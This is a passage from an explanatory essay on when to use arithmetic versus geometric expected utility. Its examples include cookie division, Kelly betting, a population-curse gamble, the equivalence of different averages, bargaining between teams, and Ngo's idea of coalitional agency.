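Nor does a missing unit force anyone to multiply, since the donor could instead rescale her theories and add them.

The rule also makes fairness depend on not knowing how a cookie's value to one person compares with its value to another. If you discovered that a cookie is worth a thousand times as much to Tom, you would have to switch to E and give him all ten. Garrabrant treats the lack of a common unit as one argument for G, not as a requirement for using it, and also thinks the Nash solution may be fairer.

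### Where the quantity has a natural zero

In the comments on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, a 2024 essay, one reader proposed using G for wealth and E for welfare or strength of desire. Losing all your money is much worse than doubling it is good, and under G an even chance of doubling or halving your wealth is neither good nor bad. Welfare can be negative, and there is no obvious limit to how bad an outcome can be, so the product used to calculate G may be undefined.

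One reply is that if welfare has a lower bound, we can add a constant that makes every value non-negative. But the lower the bound, the closer G gets to E. Suppose a gamble gives you an even chance of welfare 9 or −1, for an arithmetic mean of 4. If the lowest possible welfare is −10, we add 10, take the geometric mean of 19 and 9, and subtract 10 again, so the gamble is worth 3.08. If the lowest possible welfare is −1, the gamble is worth −1, the same as its worse outcome. If it is −1,000, the gamble is worth 3.99.

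The rule fits the bet on the coin and the sums of money in the urn and the mugging. In the other cases it gives answers that Garrabrant and Demski want to avoid. If utilities measure welfare or desire, Tom gets all the cookies and cause B gets the whole donation. The rule also can't distinguish the player from the saver, since hours of play and lives saved both have a natural zero. That zero makes multiplying possible, but the saver still has good reason to add.

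### Where gains compound

Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, connects the two averages to two ways of repeating a gamble. Under additive repetition, the same amounts are at stake each time, and the gamble with the highest arithmetic average does best in the long run. Under multiplicative repetition, the same proportions are at stake, and the gamble with the highest geometric average does best.

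In his example, a wizard offers a planet of a million people two curses. Under one, the population never changes. Under the other, a fair coin toss in each generation decides whether the population grows by 50 percent or shrinks by 40 percent. The expected population grows by 5 percent per generation and reaches about 131 million after 100 generations. But a head and a tail multiply the population by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 of each only about 5,150 people are left. Almost every sequence of tosses ends in extinction if it goes on long enough, and the average is high because of a few sequences with unusually many heads.

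Suppose everyone in a large society takes this gamble independently, each staking their own utility. Without sharing, each person's utility shrinks in the long run by about 5 percent per round. If the winners give half their gains to the losers, winners gain 25 percent and losers lose 15 percent, so long-run growth is about 3 percent per round. If everyone shares everything, each person gains 5 percent per round with near certainty. This approach places the boundary according to whether people pool their results, which we can observe, unlike consent. On this approach, you average arithmetically over people who pool their results and geometrically over successive rounds.

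This is the strongest argument for G when someone bets on the coin repeatedly, but it doesn't apply to the cookies, the house or the donation, where nothing compounds. For a single toss, Harwood says you needn't repeat the gamble, because imagining the repetitions shows its general tendency. But you could imagine either kind of repetition, and he leaves us to decide which suits the situation.

Garrabrant's essay *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* adds an evolutionary argument. If Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money, natural selection might favour creatures that think geometrically. He admits that his case is far from sound. Even if the argument is right, it explains why people find G appealing without showing that they should use it.

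### Arithmetic everywhere

The orthodox rule is to use E for all uncertainty, so no boundary is needed. MacAskill and colleagues apply it to uncertainty about moral theories, and Harsanyi's theorem extends it to groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides the arguments for expected utility into representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and statistical arguments about the long run. The wizard's curse shows that the long-run arguments favour E only when gains add up or people share them.

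The rule gives stable answers. An agent that follows it passes on the locked suitcase and values all three urns equally, and its choices don't depend on how anyone groups the hypotheses. Critics object to the answers themselves, such as giving Tom every cookie, letting a barely credible theory control a donation, or being indifferent to tossing a coin for a kidney.

Including diminishing returns in the utility function doesn't help Maya much on its own. If both people's utilities were proportional to the square root of the number of cookies they got, but Tom's were still a thousand times larger for the same number, Maya would get about a hundred-thousandth of a cookie. A defender who says we want to split the cookies only because we expect diminishing returns therefore also has to deny that Tom's utility is really a thousand times larger.

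The best case for E is an example Harwood repeats from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a thousand people will die unless you act. You can save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1 percent chance of saving them all. The second option has a higher expected number of lives saved (10 versus 1) but a lower geometric average (0 versus 1). Everyone in danger would still vote for the second option, since it gives each of them a 1 percent chance of survival instead of 0.1 percent.

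This example counts against using G for chance, but not against using it for people. If we average arithmetically over chance for each person and then geometrically over people, as Alice and Bob do, the options score 0.001 and 0.01, so the second option ranks higher.

### Geometric everywhere

Harwood considers the opposite rule for chance, which is to choose the option with the highest geometric average of whatever you care about. He finds it appealing in some cases and absurd in others.

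The main problem is that a gamble with a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 99 percent chance of doubling the population scores zero, the same as one with those chances reversed.

This breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose a population of a million faces three options: extinction, a guaranteed fall to a thousand, and a guaranteed rise to two million. Continuity requires some mixture of extinction and the rise to be exactly as good as the fall. But a mixture scores zero if it includes any chance of extinction and two million if it includes none, so no mixture scores a thousand.

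Harwood suggests replacing each zero with a tiny positive number and seeing which gamble scores higher as that number shrinks. This amounts to choosing the gamble with the lowest chance of extinction and comparing the other outcomes only if there is a tie. The rule ranks the two gambles above sensibly, but continuity still fails, and the agent would accept losing 99.9 percent of the population to avoid an extinction risk of one in 10^100,000. Harwood thinks this trade is no more absurd than those made by an agent that uses E, which would give up almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

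The rule also makes choices depend on people they don't affect. Suppose a million other people live safely on the same planet as the thousand. If you average the total population geometrically, saving one person scores 1,000,001 and the gamble scores about 1,000,010, so you now gamble. This happens because the stakes are now a small fraction of the total, and G is close to E for small proportional changes. By the same reasoning, the captain of a damaged fleet might need to know whether another fleet, light years away, had survived before deciding how to rescue his own passengers. Harwood replies that it isn't strange for a hundred deaths to matter more when they are the last hundred humans.

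A more thorough version would put nothing inside a unit, but Garrabrant warned that such an agent may never maximize anything. Suppose one act is worth 9 and another is worth 1, and each unit of utility counts as a separate party in favor of the act that provides it. The agent would then choose the better act with probability p = 0.9, which maximizes p⁹ × (1 − p). Its expected utility would be 8.2 instead of 9, because it would still choose the worse act a tenth of the time despite knowing which is better.

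*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* nevertheless tries to build an agent this way, because its author wants a theory with fewer components. The simplest members are counters. One scores the world by its number of dollars and another by its number of paperclips, and the larger agent multiplies their scores. Counters have an obvious zero and scale, but their scores always rise with quantity, whereas many goals have a target, such as keeping a body at about 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit.

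The essay's solution is to pair a counter that scores the temperature T with one that scores 197.2 − T. The product T × (197.2 − T) is highest at 98.6. Outside the range from 0 to 197.2, one score is negative and the bargain breaks down, but a person would die well before reaching either limit. The essay doesn't settle what such counters would believe or which actions they would control. It also acknowledges Garrabrant's warning, since ten counters with ten different goals, only one of which the agent can achieve at a time, may choose each with a probability of a tenth.

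### Why a single average makes no difference

Using E for everything and using G for everything seem like opposite rules, but apart from the problem of zeros they describe the same kind of agent. StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, proves this for a large family of averages. Each one transforms the values with an increasing function f, takes the arithmetic mean and then reverses the transformation:

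M[V] = f⁻¹(E[f(V)])

If f leaves the values unchanged, M is the arithmetic expectation E. If f is the logarithm, M is the geometric expectation G. If f(V) = −1/V, M is the harmonic expectation, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. If V is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the three averages are 5, 3 and 1.8.

An agent can make the same choices with any of these averages, as long as we adjust its utilities. Suppose an agent that uses G has to choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 1 or 9. An agent that uses E will make the same choice if we replace each value V with ln V, and so will one that uses the harmonic expectation if we replace V with 1/(3 − ln V).

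| | Utilities for G | Utilities for E | Utilities for the harmonic expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Middle outcome | 4 | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| Best outcome | 9 | 2.20 | 1.25 |
| Even chance of best or worst | 3 | 1.10 | 0.53 |

All three agents prefer the sure outcome, and they would agree about any other lottery over these outcomes too. In general, an agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if we can represent it as maximizing the geometric expectation of some positive function, and the same is true of the harmonic expectation. StrivingForLegibility expects the result to extend to zero, but the extinction example shows that continuity fails there.

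Harwood thinks this equivalence can mislead. Two people might agree on how good every certain outcome is and still disagree about gambles, because one uses E and the other G. He finds it odd to say that they have different utility functions. A commenter on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* asked whether the right average then depends on how we score the outcomes, since scores that are already logarithmic would call for E. The essay's author replied that ranking certain outcomes still leaves open how to choose between lotteries. The two sides disagree about whether a number for how good an outcome is means anything apart from the gambles someone would accept for it.

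Nesting one kind of average inside itself changes nothing either. If an agent takes the geometric expectation over parties of each party's geometric expectation, the exponential from the inner average cancels the logarithm from the outer one:

G[G[V]] = exp(E[ln(exp(E[ln V]))]) = exp(E[E[ln V]])

The two arithmetic averages on the right merge into one, so the agent is again an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. It would still split the cookies evenly, but it would be indifferent to tossing a coin for the kidney.

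With E inside G, the logarithm has nothing to cancel:

G[E[U]] = exp(E[ln(E[U])])

The two averages therefore can't be combined into one, which is why Garrabrant's agent can prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes. StrivingForLegibility treats the equivalence as an impossibility result, because one kind of average alone can't model a group that prefers the toss.

### Bargaining between teams

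A boundary can also enclose other boundaries. Suppose six people form two teams of three, and each team chooses by multiplying its members' gains over what they would get alone. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* finds that if the teams then consider working together, a bargain between the two teams isn't the same as one bargain among all six people.

Let s and t be the two teams' scores under a joint plan, and let b and c be their scores if they don't cooperate. A single bargain among all six people maximizes s × t. A bargain between the teams maximizes

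(s − b) × (t − c) = st − cs − bt + bc

The last term is the same for every plan, but the two middle terms can change which plan is best. Suppose the teams score 4 and 1 without cooperating. One joint plan would give them 5 and 6, and another 7 and 4. The six people would choose the first plan, because the product of its scores is 30, against 28 for the second. The teams would choose the second, because its gains are 3 and 3, with a product of 9, while the first plan's gains are 1 and 5, with a product of 5.

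The middle terms disappear only if b and c are both zero, meaning each team has a member who gains nothing from belonging to it. Pooling worked for you, Kelly and Marge because having no money counted as zero for every bettor, alone or in a group.

With three or more parties, it is also unclear what happens if they don't agree, because some of them might team up and leave out the others. The essay assumes everyone would act separately, and lists the general problem as an open question.

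### A theory for every scale

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, wants a scale-free theory of agency, one that would apply equally to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. His essay *Coalitional agency* names Garrabrant's series as a significant influence. It proposes that the most natural agents may be coalitions, and that an agent with a single narrow goal results from a coalition breaking down badly. Ngo admits in the essay that all this is "speculative and vague". In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he still holds that the principles of agency are scale-free, so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment.

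He starts from the problem that members of a coalition can lie about their utilities, and that the loser of a coin toss has a reason to go back on the deal. So instead of simply multiplying at every level, he looks for procedures in which each member does best by being honest, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Members would bargain over which procedure to adopt, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. For coalitions inside a single mind, he suggests a prediction market for beliefs and an auction for actions.

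One critic objected that two agents who merge should want a result that neither could improve on without hurting the other. An agent that maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities can achieve this by settling ties with a coin toss. Ngo replied that such an agent would need more power than either party would trust it with, so they might reasonably accept some waste to keep a say. Another reader, commenting on geometric rationality in general, thought that in that case we should call the procedure an institution, not a preference. On that view, Alice and Bob could have a fair rule for choosing a city without being a single agent with geometrically rational preferences.

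Another objection is that some scales are more natural than others. The parts of one organism live or die together, so evolution strongly favors cooperation among them, while separate organisms also compete. On this view, the individual would be a natural unit for evolved creatures. The same commenter found the case less clear for engineered agents, though developers usually train today's language models one at a time, which may make the single model a natural unit too.
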